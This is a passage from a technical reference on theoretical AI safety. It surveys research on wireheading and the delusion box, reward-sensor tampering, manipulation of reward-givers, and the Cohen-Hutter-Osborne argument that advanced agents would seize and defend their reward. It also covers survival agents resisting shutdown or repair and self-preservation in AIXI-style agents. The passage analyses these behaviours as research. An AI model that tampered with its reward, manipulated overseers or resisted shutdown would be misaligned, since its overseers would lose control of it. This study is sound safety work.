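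In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a switch that is on or off. The world resets the switch at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. The agent normally sees the switch's position, but it can choose to see a value it picks instead. At each step it predicts the switch's next position, and its utility is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

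An agent that watches the switch is certain to win three bets in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps the delusion on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The model includes the fact that a chosen observation carries no information about the switch, so the agent cannot improve its estimate by making one up. If the designers had instead given a score of 1 whenever the bet matched the observation, the agent would choose to observe whatever it had bet on and score 1 every time.

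The agent needs to observe its environment without the delusion box only once every four steps, and using the box during the other three neither helps nor hurts it. Hibbard acknowledges a more serious version of this problem. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and places no value on continued observation. His design removes the reason to use the box, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid the box only when the agent still has something to learn.

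The drawback is that designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. "The variable you observe" is clear in a world with one switch. Hibbard's more realistic example, "1 when John Smith is healthy", requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns. The description might match nothing, or several things. Hibbard admits that the method cannot work in an arbitrary environment, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what objects to expect.

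Hibbard returned to this in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), where he argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as shooting itself with a pistol it mistook for a hair dryer. But a model can be accurate about pistols and still identify the wrong thing as John Smith. If the description of him relies on photographs, a convincing dummy might satisfy it, and an agent that maximizes utility has a reason to look for such mismatches.

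Hibbard proves that the agents in his examples avoid self-delusion, but he has no proof for a broad class of agents. He separately argues that an agent like this would not rewrite its own utility function.

### Learning what the reward stands for

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep the convenience of reward without its main weakness. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can tamper with the evidence, as their chess example shows.

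The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose it, and it can set its reward sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions. Losing is bad under the true one, to which the agent assigns a probability of 2/3, and good under the other.

| Position | Losing is bad (probability 2/3) | Losing is good (probability 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Agent loses | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always behaves exactly like an ordinary reward agent, so it still has a reason to tamper with its sensor.

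Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, given its beliefs about utility, that state s really deserves reward r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain to see a 1, but believes with probability only 1/3 that a loss deserves it. The rule therefore forbids the plan. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3, so the rule allows it. But this is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

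The general proof is short. Under the rule, the agent's average belief in each utility function after seeing the reward must equal its belief beforehand:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The agent can still learn from the reward it sees, but it cannot expect that reward to change its beliefs in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's example, you should come to believe there is milk in the fridge when you see it, not when you decide to look. Because the agent's beliefs must stay the same on average, the value of an action no longer depends on reward and becomes the expected utility of the resulting state under the agent's present beliefs.

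So the agent has no incentive to tamper, although the rule doesn't exclude every faulty sensor. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position because both functions predict 0 there. Everitt and Hutter also list a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as acceptable in this example. But after a loss, that sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, and the rule requires 1/3, so their own definition excludes it.

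They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The reward agent always chose the setting that reported the highest reward. Under most parameter settings, the rule allowed the new agent to choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

The result requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. To ensure this, designers must identify some states in which they are sure the agent is not deluded, and work backwards from the rewards the agent expects there. The minimum number of such states is the number of possible utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards, rounded up. Two states were enough for the toy world, which had ten functions and seven rewards, but a million functions with seven rewards would require at least 142,858. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward,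 and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open problem.

They also found a gap in Hibbard's reply. The sensor is part of the world, so a utility function defined on the state of the world can equal 1 whenever the sensor reads 1, and an agent with that function will tamper with the sensor. To prevent this, the utility function must not depend on the sensor's state. In the learning version, this should hold for every utility function the agent considers, because a function that equals the observed reward fits all possible evidence, so the agent can never rule it out.

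An agent could also cheat without tampering with its sensor, by threatening or manipulating the person who gives the reward. The theory treats that person as a fixed source of correct judgements. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, distinguishes this problem from self-delusion and traces the concern to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI. He proposes that the agent compare how people would have valued an action's results before it with how they value them afterwards. If the action has raised their valuation by changing their values, the agent counts it as worth nothing.

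This would rule out making people easier to please, and it might also rule out teaching someone to enjoy music. The agent learns the rule from its past actions and has to generalize it to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would generalize correctly, and thinks designers may have to settle for estimating the probability that it would.

### The 2022 argument about advanced agents

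The delusion box by itself harms nobody, but in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give reasons to expect that an advanced agent would discover such a device in the real world and that the results would be disastrous.

Imagine that people watch an agent work and type a score into a computer, which sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The distant explanation is that reward depends on how satisfied people are with its work. The near explanation is that reward is whatever number the computer sends. Both fit everything the agent has seen so far, but they disagree about what would happen if the agent changed the number itself. The argument relies on six assumptions about how the agent would deal with this uncertainty:

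1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it thinks of both explanations.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them, so it runs a test if the test is worthwhile.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distant explanation that would lead it to ignore the near one.
4. A test would cost it little, whichever explanation is correct.
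5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win, including a contest with people who try to stop it.

The agent would test an explanation that it considers unlikely if enough steps remain for it to benefit. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step by honest work and gives the near explanation a probability of 5 per cent. A test takes ten steps, in which the agent gives up 8 units of reward. If the near explanation is right, the agent can then earn 1 per step instead of 0.8. With 10,000 steps to go, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × 9,990, or about 100 units, so the agent runs the test. With 100 steps to go, the expected gain is only 0.9 units, and the agent keeps working.

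If the agent runs the test, it learns that its reward depends on the number itself. It can then raise its expected reward further by reducing the chance that anyone will ever change the number back. Some risk always remains, so the agent always gains from putting more energy and equipment into defence, and people need those resources too. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

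Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about any sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes in a complex environment. They agree that most known cases of agents exploiting a badly specified objective have been harmless, and that designers can usually correct the objective. They are still worried, partly because human preferences are too complex to write down. If they are right, an accurate sensor would not be enough to make an agent safe, and Hibbard's model-based agents could be dangerous too.

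Several of the six assumptions are open to challenge. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards could well have a strong bias towards the distant explanation, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of the Earth with a computer on it. This protection is weaker for agents that do economic work, since they need a model of the real world anyway. As the calculation shows, an agent that cares only about the near future may have no reason to run the test. Designers could also seal the agent and its human operator in a room until the task is over, which might give a theoretical reason to think the agent cannot reach anything outside. All these designs limit the agent in some way, and the argument still applies to any long-term planner built without such limits.

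In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen also discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent works out what people want by watching them. Everitt and Hutter had already warned that the simplest form of this method has the same weakness. An agent that can tamper with what it sees can make people appear to want something easier.

The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe is weaker than the argument that uncertainty leads to testing. An agent that already expects nearly full reward gains very little from more protection, and it would risk that reward by fighting humanity. It would start a fight only if it expected to win so reliably that fighting was safer than leaving people able to interfere. The sixth assumption makes that plausible for an agent far more capable than its opponents, but gives little reason to expect it from one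 that is only somewhat more capable.

### Do trained agents want reward?

The most basic objection is that an agent trained with reward need not care about reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes reward as something that strengthens whatever thinking led to it. If people press a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, they strengthen its habits of noticing and collecting trash. The robot may later understand that pressing the button changes how it thinks. But it has no history of acting for the sake of the button, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because it can foresee that pressing the button itself would make it focus on the button and collect less trash.

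Turner argues that training, which selects agents that get a lot of reward, need not produce agents that want it. He points out that evolution selected animals for the number of their descendants without producing animals that pursue that number. Training for reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward, such as tidy floors. The theorems which guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the most rewarding behaviour usually assume that it tries everything, which no sensible agent would do in a world where some actions are deadly or addictive.

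Turner grants that AIXI would seize control of its reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that produces something like AIXI in the limit. His objection is therefore compatible with Ring and Orseau's Statement 1, but implies that the statement predicts little about trained systems. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without building a model of the environment.

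A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the thesis fails even there because of meta-learning, in which training produces an agent that itself learns while it acts. For example, an agent might be trained on thousands of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. It cannot know in advance what counts as success in a new game, so it has to try things, watch the score, work out what raises it and do more of that. An agent that does this well is deliberately pursuing reward, whatever its deeper motive. Turner allows that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is the one thing the tasks have in common, but he expects other motives to be stronger.

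The evidence from video games is a good reason to expect that capable agents will learn to reason about where their reward comes from, which is part of what the 2022 argument assumes. It doesn't show what such an agent would do if it could get the score without playing the game. An agent could correctly predict that an action would bring more reward and still not take it, just as a monk might refuse a drug that he correctly expects to feel better than any meditation.

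## Agents that can be rewritten or killed, 2011–2016

The agents that use the delusion box risk nothing by doing so, because nothing in their world can harm them. Orseau and Ring (2011) dropped this assumption in a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. They let an AIXI-style agent modify its own code and gave the environment read-only access to that code. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and the program that will choose its next action, which may be a copy of the current one. The environment cannot change this program, but it can respond to what it reads, for example by giving a reward only to agents whose code contains a particular line.

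Such an agent is mortal only in the sense that it can turn itself into a program that no longer maximizes its utility, since no outside force can destroy it.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring asked whether reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would ever modify themselves to their own detriment. To compare the four, they invented the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent very high utility if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same action whatever it observes. Because the environment can read the agent's code, the agent can't get the utility by pretending to accept.

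According to *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, a utility maximizer accepts the offer to become a simpleton because the offer is worth more than anything it could achieve otherwise. Suppose an agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects to earn 0.7 per step on its own, or 70 in total. As a simpleton it would receive 1 per step, or 100. The agent gives up its whole ability to reason for a gain of 30 units, and its calculation counts the loss of the ability itself only if the utility function includes it.

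The offer may also be false, and according to LessWrong, an agent that accepts a false offer ends up with very little because it can no longer do anything about its situation. If a false offer yields no reward, the agent in the example gains by accepting only when it is more than 70 per cent sure that the offer is genuine. An agent that sends a program to a delusion box that doesn't exist loses at most one step's reward, 0.7, before going back to work, whereas an agent that accepts a false offer loses all 70. Even if the offer is genuine at first, the environment has to keep providing the promised reward for 100 steps, and a simpleton cannot make it do so.

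Accepting a genuine offer does not harm the agent, judged by its own utility function. But its designers lose if they built it to do some work and now own a program that outputs the same action forever.

### An environment that can write the code

In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau go further and let the environment rewrite the agent. The inner environment stores the agent's code, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it, so the environment can damage the code but can't slow its execution.

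At each step the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a description of the program it requests as its successor. The environment returns an observation o″ and a program c, which will choose the next action. c may be the program the agent requested, a damaged copy of it, a less intelligent program, or no program at all.

Ring and Orseau call such agents fully modifiable and have to change AIXI's value recursion to describe them. Here o combines o″ and c, h′ is the history after the new observation, and a′ is the action that the returned program c chooses after h′.

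vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [ w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′a′) ]

AIXI's recursion has a maximum where the fully modifiable agent's recursion has a′. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step, whereas the modifiable agent works out what its code will actually do, even if that code has been changed. Suppose ten steps remain, and the agent's original code could get a reward of 1 per step, but a simpleton's code would get only 0.2. If the environment has just replaced the original code with the simpleton's, AIXI's recursion still gives the future a value of 10, while the modifiable agent's recursion gives it a value of 2.

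The agent judges every possible future by the utility function u in its original code, even a future in which another program has replaced that code. Everitt (2016) concludes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

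### The survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent whose utility depends only on its code. Its utility is 1 at every step when its program c is identical to the original program c₀, and 0 otherwise, so improving the code lowers its utility as much as deleting it does. Like the reward agent, it gives full weight to every step in a window of fixed length.

The survival agent cannot fake its own survival, because the delusion box alters only o″ and the agent receives the report of its code by a separate route. This is a convenient feature of the model, since a real machine would have to inspect its own memory through some sensor or routine, which it could also tamper with. Because faked observations contain no information about threats to the agent's code, Ring and Orseau expect the survival agent in the model to avoid the box unless the environment modifies agents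 for not using it.

A survival agent has some reason to explore, since understanding its world better helps it avoid danger. But according to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 does nothing to the agent, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it on the next. Deletion acts as a punishment, although the agent receives no reward signal.

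To see why the agent stops, suppose it looks 100 steps ahead and assigns probability p to this environment. If the belief is correct, trying action 0 costs it one unit of utility. If it is wrong, action 0 might at the very best save all 100 units. Trying it can therefore be worthwhile only if

(1 − p) · 100 > p

which fails once p is above 100/101, or about 0.99. From then on the agent always chooses action 1. This environment predicts the result of every such choice with certainty, so as long as its predictions keep coming true, p never falls and the agent never has a reason to try again.

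The agent might be wrong, because the real world could behave like this environment until the last time the agent chooses action 0 and then change completely. Choosing action 0 would then reveal a threat to the agent's code, but Ring and Orseau point out that the agent would never find out. An agent whose only goal is survival can thus settle into a simple routine and miss information it needs to survive.

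### When a reward agent acts like a survival agent

A fully modifiable reward agent can still program the delusion box to report a reward of 1 at every step, but only while it controls its own actions. The optimal reward agent (one that already knows the true environment) is therefore equivalent to the optimal survival agent (Statement 6).

Ring and Orseau argue for this under two conditions. First, the agent's program can only be the original or one particular simpleton, a program that always takes action 0, makes the box output 0, and specifies itself as the next program. Second, an observation can contain the inner environment's true output, including the true reward, alongside the reward the box reports, so the agent can fake its reward and still observe the true output.

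An optimal reward-maximizing agent makes the box report 1 and gets a reward of 1 while its original code is in charge, but the box outputs 0 and the reward is 0 while the simpleton is in charge. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. Both agents also weight the future in the same way, so they make the same choices.

The reward agent and the survival agent are equivalent except for a one-step difference in timing. The reward at step t depends on the code that programmed the box one step earlier, while the survival agent's utility at step t depends on its code at step t. Losing its code at the last step of its window therefore lowers the survival agent's utility but not the reward agent's reward.

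The restriction to two programs matters much more. Suppose the environment could also install a different program, perhaps a shorter one, that sets the box to 1 just as reliably. The reward agent would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to prevent the change, whereas the survival agent would resist. With a wider choice of programs, a reward agent would protect its faked reward, and would protect its own code only as far as that reward depends on it.

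In this model, the flow of reward depends on the agent's code because the agent must send its program to the box at every step. If the box kept running the last program it received, a simpleton could collect a reward of 1 forever, and the agent would lose nothing by becoming one. Agents with the same utility function may therefore protect their code or let it be replaced, depending on what their successors will receive.

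Ring and Orseau think the special case applies more widely, and that real reward agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. The core of the argument carries over, because an agent that can get maximum reward from the box at any time has nothing more to gain from its task. The only use left for its intelligence is dealing with whatever might interrupt it, including people who intend to switch it off or repair it.

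The inference from the optimal agent to a learning one is weaker. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that the learner will behave similarly and become identical in the limit. Statement 5 gives a reason to doubt this, because a learning survival agent can stop exploring long before it knows what the optimal one knows. The two learners might also try different things and stop at different points.

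### Agents that must blind themselves to use the box

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the delusion box blinds them to danger.

Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeking agent either to look for a safe state and then use the box for long enough to fake success, or to give up on the box and pursue its goal in the inner environment. The box becomes more attractive if pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous. They suggest that the agent could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment. Eliminating threats may harm others, unlike hiding, but the agent's utility function does not distinguish between them. It favours whichever method gives the best chance of enough undisturbed time.

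For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that passes every observation through the box unchanged. As long as the agent keeps its code, it can make the box print a predictable sequence and never make an error. If it became the simpleton, it would face the real world, which is too complicated to predict well for a long time. If learning the world takes about 1,000 errors, an agent with a window of 1,000 steps would lose nearly all its utility, while an agent that looks a million steps ahead would lose only a tenth of one per cent. Both agents therefore have some reason to protect their code. But they can learn about threats only by looking at the world, which means making the errors that they use the box to avoid. Ring and Orseau call this a cruel dilemma and suspect that the agent will often choose the box.

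### Why the knowledge seeker does not reduce to a survival agent

A knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it couldn't design experiments if it were rewritten as a simpleton. According to Statement 7, it still does not become a survival agent.

Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler, related agent, a surprise-seeking agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If a rewritten agent receives only a predictable 0, it is never surprised, so any surprise implies that the code is intact. But an intact agent facing a blank wall isn't surprised either. Intact code is therefore necessary for utility but not sufficient, whereas it was both for the reward agent with its box.

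A choice between a sealed room and an expedition illustrates the difference. In the room, nothing can reach the agent's code, and nothing ever happens. On the expedition, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of losing its code before it learns anything. If it survives, it makes three observations. Each rules out half, by weight, of the environments it still considers possible, so their total weight falls from 1 to 1/8.

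| Agent | Value of the room | Value of the expedition | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival agent (chance of keeping its code) | 1 | 0.8 | Room |
| Knowledge seeker (minus the expected remaining weight) | −1 | −(0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1) = −0.3 | Expedition |

In this example the knowledge seeker would leave the room for any chance of survival above zero. If the room had a window that let it rule out half of the environments, staying would be worth −0.5, and the agent would leave only if its chance of survival were above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge seeker as somewhat more timorous under the threat of death, but how timorous it is depends on what it could learn without risking death.

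The argument shows only that the two utility functions differ. If every danger to the agent's code also threatens its research, a knowledge seeker may defend itself as strongly as a survival agent. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished learning.

### Death as missing probability

In these models, rewriting an agent doesn't quite kill it, because its original utility function still scores whatever happens next and the environment can restore its code. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death more strictly in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where a dead agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

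They find this kind of death already present in AIXI's mathematics, in the probability lost to programs that stop printing. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ν(o | ha)

Here ν is a semimeasure and o includes the reward. In the lamp example, the silent program Dud made L equal to 0.24 at the second step. Interpreting L as the probability of death fits how the theory defines an agent. A policy chooses an action after a history that ends in an observation, so if no observation arrives, the policy cannot choose an action and the interaction stops. Any sequence of death probabilities corresponds to infinitely many semimeasures.

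A more familiar way to model death is as a state with no exit, in which the agent sees the same observation and receives the same reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximizes reward. They take any environment with missing probability and build a second one that adds a special death observation. The second environment produces this observation with exactly the probability missing from the first, so its probabilities add up to 1. It then repeats the observation forever with a reward of 0.

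Any policy has the same value in both environments. Its expected reward in the second is a sum over possible futures. Futures without the death observation have the same probability and rewards as in the first environment. In futures with it, every reward from death onwards is 0, so those steps add nothing to the sum.

An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as though death gave a reward of 0, although no designer specified that value. Martin and colleagues also infer that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. That could make such an agent hard to inspect, since a designer who found no variable for death in its model might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores death.

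### Subtracting one from every reward

Designers can normally subtract the same number from every reward without changing what a reward maximizer does, because every course of action loses the same amount. This doesn't hold if the agent can die, because a dead agent receives no further rewards to subtract from.

Suppose the reward at each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent can earn 0.5 at every step for as long as it lives. Living is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Then suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward.

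| Reward per step while alive | Value of living | Value of death as missing probability | Value of death as a state whose reward shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

In the second-to-last column, the value of death stays at 0, and the agent switches from avoiding death to seeking it. In the last column, the subtraction also applies to the death state, so living is still worth 5 units more than death.

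Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows the true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a value above 0. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. AIXI's rewards usually run from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome.

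The theorems concern certain and immediate death, but the same arithmetic applies when death is only a risk. Suppose a dangerous job has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent at each step, before it receives that step's reward. Even if the job pays the maximum reward of 1, it is worth only 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so the agent prefers the safe job that pays 0.5. Designers who choose rewards between 0 and 1 therefore build a very cautious agent, perhaps without noticing.

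Designers can also model death explicitly as a state and choose its reward, or rescale the probabilities with Solomonoff's normalization. Rescaling makes the agent assign no probability to death, so shifting the rewards no longer changes its behavior.

Martin and colleagues suggest a possible use for negative rewards in the shutdown problem, in which an agent may resist people who try to turn it off. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself but would at first be unable to. If it became capable enough, it would do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, so the negative rewards would act as a tripwire. Earlier tripwire proposals required designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a very intelligent agent might find a way around it. This proposal needs no such condition because the agent itself wants to be destroyed.

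They call the proposal tentative, and warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The tripwire works only once the agent is able to destroy itself, and it may be able to do serious harm before then. An agent that can't reach its own off switch might find it easier to frighten people into pressing it. But if the switch is easy to reach, the agent presses it immediately and does no work.

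The delusion box causes a further problem, because an agent whose rewards run from −1 to 0 can use it to report a reward of 0 to itself forever. That is worth as much as death, so the agent has no reason to prefer destroying itself. The designers would have to keep the highest possible reward below 0 and prevent the agent from reporting a higher one.

### Why AIXI becomes more confident that it will survive

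In the results so far, the agent knows how dangerous its environment is. AIXI has to estimate the danger, and Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate can be systematically wrong.

They compare the true environment, which carries some risk of death, with a safe twin made by Solomonoff normalisation, which is identical except that the agent never dies. Whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it, what happened was more probable in the twin than in the true environment, so the agent's belief shifts towards the twin. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the true environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

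As an example, suppose a robot has to cross a bridge at every step. The bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, but the robot starts out believing that it is equally likely to be dangerous in this way or completely sound. Each successful crossing multiplies the robot's odds that the bridge is dangerous by 0.9. At some point a safe road opens, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while the bridge gives 0.6. With the same discount as before, the road is worth 5, and the bridge is worth 6 if it is sound and 2.84 if it is dangerous.

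| Crossings survived | Chance of surviving that many | Belief that the bridge is dangerous | Value the robot gives the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 4.42 |
| 8 | 43% | 30% | 5.05 |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 5.66 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.98 |

The robot takes the road if it opens at the start, but stays on the bridge if the road opens after eight crossings, even though the bridge is just as dangerous as before. A robot that knew how dangerous the bridge was would take the road in every row. The result is unsafe because exposure to danger makes the agent less careful, and more frequent narrow escapes make it lose its caution faster.

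Seeing cracks in the bridge or watching other robots fall wouldn't help the robot either. The safe twin has the same cracks and the same accidents, and differs from the true environment only in that this one robot survives. The robot can learn from such evidence that bridges kill other robots, but not whether it is in the true environment or the safe twin.

Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero in the limit. They assume that the true environment is computable, which ensures that its safe twin is among AIXI's hypotheses. The result holds with probability 1 under the true environment. This guarantee means little when the risk is constant, because an agent that faces a 10 per cent risk at every step is certain to die eventually. But the proof also bounds the error under the safe twin's probabilities, so the result describes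 what an agent would come to believe if it kept surviving.

AIXI does not always conclude that it can't die. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and the true environment and its twin make identical predictions along the safe path, so AIXI never stops believing that a jump might kill it, even though it expects to live forever. Its belief in the danger survives only because it never tests it, which is one reason forced exploration is dangerous.

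Surviving a risk multiplies the odds in favour of the safe twin by one over the probability of surviving. If the agent starts out thinking the true environment is 1,000 times more probable than the twin, it has to survive something with a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival before it considers the two equally likely. This is somewhat reassuring for a single agent, which will usually die first or never face so much risk. But if someone runs a million copies of the agent, each with a 10 per cent risk of death per step, roughly 1,000 will still be running after 66 steps, and all of them will give the safe twin at least as much weight as the true environment.

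## Knowledge-seeking agents, 2011–2017

AIXI needs someone to decide what earns a reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, calls this person a teacher and argues that an agent that needs one is not fully autonomous. In the later journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), he adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. He proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, and places it halfway between Solomonoff's induction, which predicts without acting, and AIXI, which acts to collect reward.

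This removes the teacher but not the designer, who still chooses the agent's prior and its horizon.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau's other motive was a flaw he had found in AIXI. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), he showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and used this to prove that it can behave suboptimally. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior.

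In a simple example, AIXI can pull two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull, and lever B has so far given none. In one possible world, Dull, lever B never gives a reward. In another, Late(T), it gives none before step T and a reward of 1 at every pull from then on. There is a Late world for every T, and AIXI assigns each of them some weight.

Suppose the true world is Dull and the agent looks 99 steps ahead. A pull of B loses 0.5 if B doesn't pay, and can lead to a gain of at most 99 × 0.5 if it does. The agent therefore tries B only while it sees at least a 1 per cent chance that B will pay within its window. Each failed pull rules out every Late world whose date has passed. The Late worlds' weights have a finite sum, so the combined weight of those with dates still to come shrinks towards zero as the failed pulls continue. After some last pull, say at step 5,000, this remaining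 weight is too small ever to justify another.

Now suppose the true world is Late(5,001). It is identical to Dull up to step 5,000, so the agent behaves the same way, then pulls A forever and never discovers the difference. It earns 0.5 per step when it could earn 1, and the gap does not close even on average. The general proof must also cover every other computable environment, but it relies on the same idea, that if the agent ever stops testing, there is a world in which it stopped one step too early.

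A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, keeps pulling B, because pulling A teaches it nothing and each pull of B checks one more date. Even a small chance that B has started giving reward makes checking worthwhile, so this agent discovers the truth at step 5,001. In his 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau says this removes the dilemma between exploring and exploiting, because for a knowledge-seeking agent exploration is exploitation.

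### Three measures of knowledge

Designers of a knowledge-seeking agent need a numerical measure of how much it has learned, and Orseau and his co-authors tried three. In these measures, ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's mixture of environments assigns to the observations in history h, ν is a single environment, and w(ν) is the agent's current belief in ν.

| Agent | Utility | Expected utility of a plan |
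|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −ξ(h) | −Σₕ ξ(h)² |
| Shannon-KSA | −log₂ ξ(h) | −Σₕ ξ(h) · log₂ ξ(h) |
| KL-KSA | Ent(w before) − Ent(w after) | Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) |

The sums over h cover the histories that the plan could produce. The agents are named after the formulas on the right. Square-KSA is the knowledge-seeking agent to which Ring and Orseau offered a delusion box. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA both prefer observations that they considered improbable. The entropy −Σ ξ log₂ ξ in the second row measures how unpredictable the observations are in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

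KL-KSA's utility is instead the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment is the true one, measured by the entropy Ent(w) of its beliefs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σₕ ν(h) · log₂(ν(h)/ξ(h)) measures how far the mixture's predictions are from those of ν. As Aslanides and colleagues point out, a programmer can turn an AIXI-style agent into any of the three by changing only its utility function.

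The third measure has a longer history. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of several kinds of built-in motivation, credits it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995 as well as to Orseau's group. It also expresses the agent's value as the mutual information between future observations and the environment, which leads to a useful identity:

expected information gain = entropy of the mixture's prediction − average entropy of each environment's own prediction

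Shannon-KSA maximizes the first term. The second is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true environment.

In the lamp example from the start of this reference, the three environments, Steady, Wired and Coin, had initial probabilities of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077, and only Coin is noisy.

| First action | Entropy of the prediction | Noise | Expected information gain |
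|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.24 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Wait | 0.93 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.85 bits |

KL-KSA waits because only waiting can distinguish Steady from Wired. The reward agent in the same example presses the button unless it has at least one more step to use what it learns.

A single observation can also leave KL-KSA less certain than before. If it is 90 per cent sure of one environment and sees something nine times more probable under the only alternative, it then considers the two equally likely, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Averaged over everything it might observe, however, its entropy does not increase.

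The universal prior also creates a technical problem. The agent's belief has infinite entropy both before and after any observation, because so many environments have small but significant weights, and the difference between the two entropies is undefined. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the divergence formula and gives the agent a finite lifetime. The value is then finite. For example, ten observations with four possible values each carry at most 20 bits.

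### Convergence in deterministic worlds

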